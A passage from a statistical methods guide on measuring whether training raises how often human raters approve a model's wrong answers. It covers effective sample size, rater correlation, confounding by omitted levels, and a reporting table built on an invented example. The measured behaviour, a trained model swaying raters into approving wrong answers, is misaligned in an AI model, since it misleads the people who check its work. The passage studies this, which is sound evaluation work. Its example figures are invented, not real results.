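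A common summary of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be about as informative. If $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective number is about 24 for the 306 wrong answers in this variant and 200 for the 360 in example A. Pan and Pan reweighted 515 solved problems in this way and had an effective number of 472, because no problem had more than about twice the average weight. When the effective number is a small fraction of the actual number, a different reference mix or wider levels would work better.

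#### Raters who judge many answers

The variance formula assumes independent verdicts, but verdicts by the same rater are correlated because some raters are more lenient than others. If each rater gives $m$ verdicts and the correlation between two verdicts by the same rater is $\rho$, the variance of a copy's rate grows by a factor of roughly $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Suppose ten raters each judge 10 of the untrained copy's 100 wrong answers, ten others do the same for the trained copy, and the correlation is 0.1. The factor is then 1.9, and the interval widens from ±13 points to about ±18.

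If the same people judge both copies equally often, their leniency largely cancels out of the difference. But the trained copy still sways some raters more than others, and ten raters are a small sample. Comparing each rater's own figures for the two copies, as Wen and colleagues did for error rates, accounts for this. So does repeatedly resampling whole raters at random and recalculating the result, ideally while resampling questions too. Five verdicts on each of 20 wrong answers also aren't 100 independent verdicts, because all five raters face the same argument.

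#### Levels that leave something out

Keiding and Clayton give an early example of levels that left out an important variable. In 1882 the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard compared deaths among Danish doctors from 1815 to 1870 with the number expected from death rates in the general male population. National rates by age gave 301 expected deaths. The actual number was 341, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But the doctors had spent about 80% of their combined years in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where men died younger. Rates by both age and place gave 392 expected deaths, which made the doctors look healthy.

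Westergaard advised dividing the cases until further division no longer changed the result. A rater study with a few hundred wrong answers will run out of data long before that point, but researchers can at least try a second measure of difficulty and report whether the result changes. They can also use the both-wrong rate as a check.

### The smallest useful table

If a study publishes a few counts for each level, readers can calculate the pooled rate, the level rates, the change under any reference mix, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test and the number of approved wrong answers per question asked. The table should keep a row or column for a level with no mistakes, as Pan and Pan did for problem sizes that never occurred in their data, so that readers don't mistake an omission for a zero rate.

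Along with the counts, a study needs to state the number of raters, the number of verdicts each gave, how it counted undecided raters, and which reference mix the researchers chose and when. The version below uses example H and adds the invented assumptions that the model declined no questions, that training created no new mistakes, and that raters approved 15 of the 60 lasting easy mistakes before training. The intervals treat the verdicts as independent.

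| Invented example H (before / after training) | Easy | Hard | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Questions declined | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Wrong answers | 300 / 60 | 300 / 300 | 600 / 360 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 60 / 6 | 180 / 195 | 240 / 201 |
| Questions wrong both times | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| Approved among those | 15 / 6 | 180 / 195 | 195 / 201 |
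| Change in false-positive rate, with 95% interval | −10 ± 9 points | +5 ± 8 points | −2.5 ± 6 points, weighted by all questions asked |
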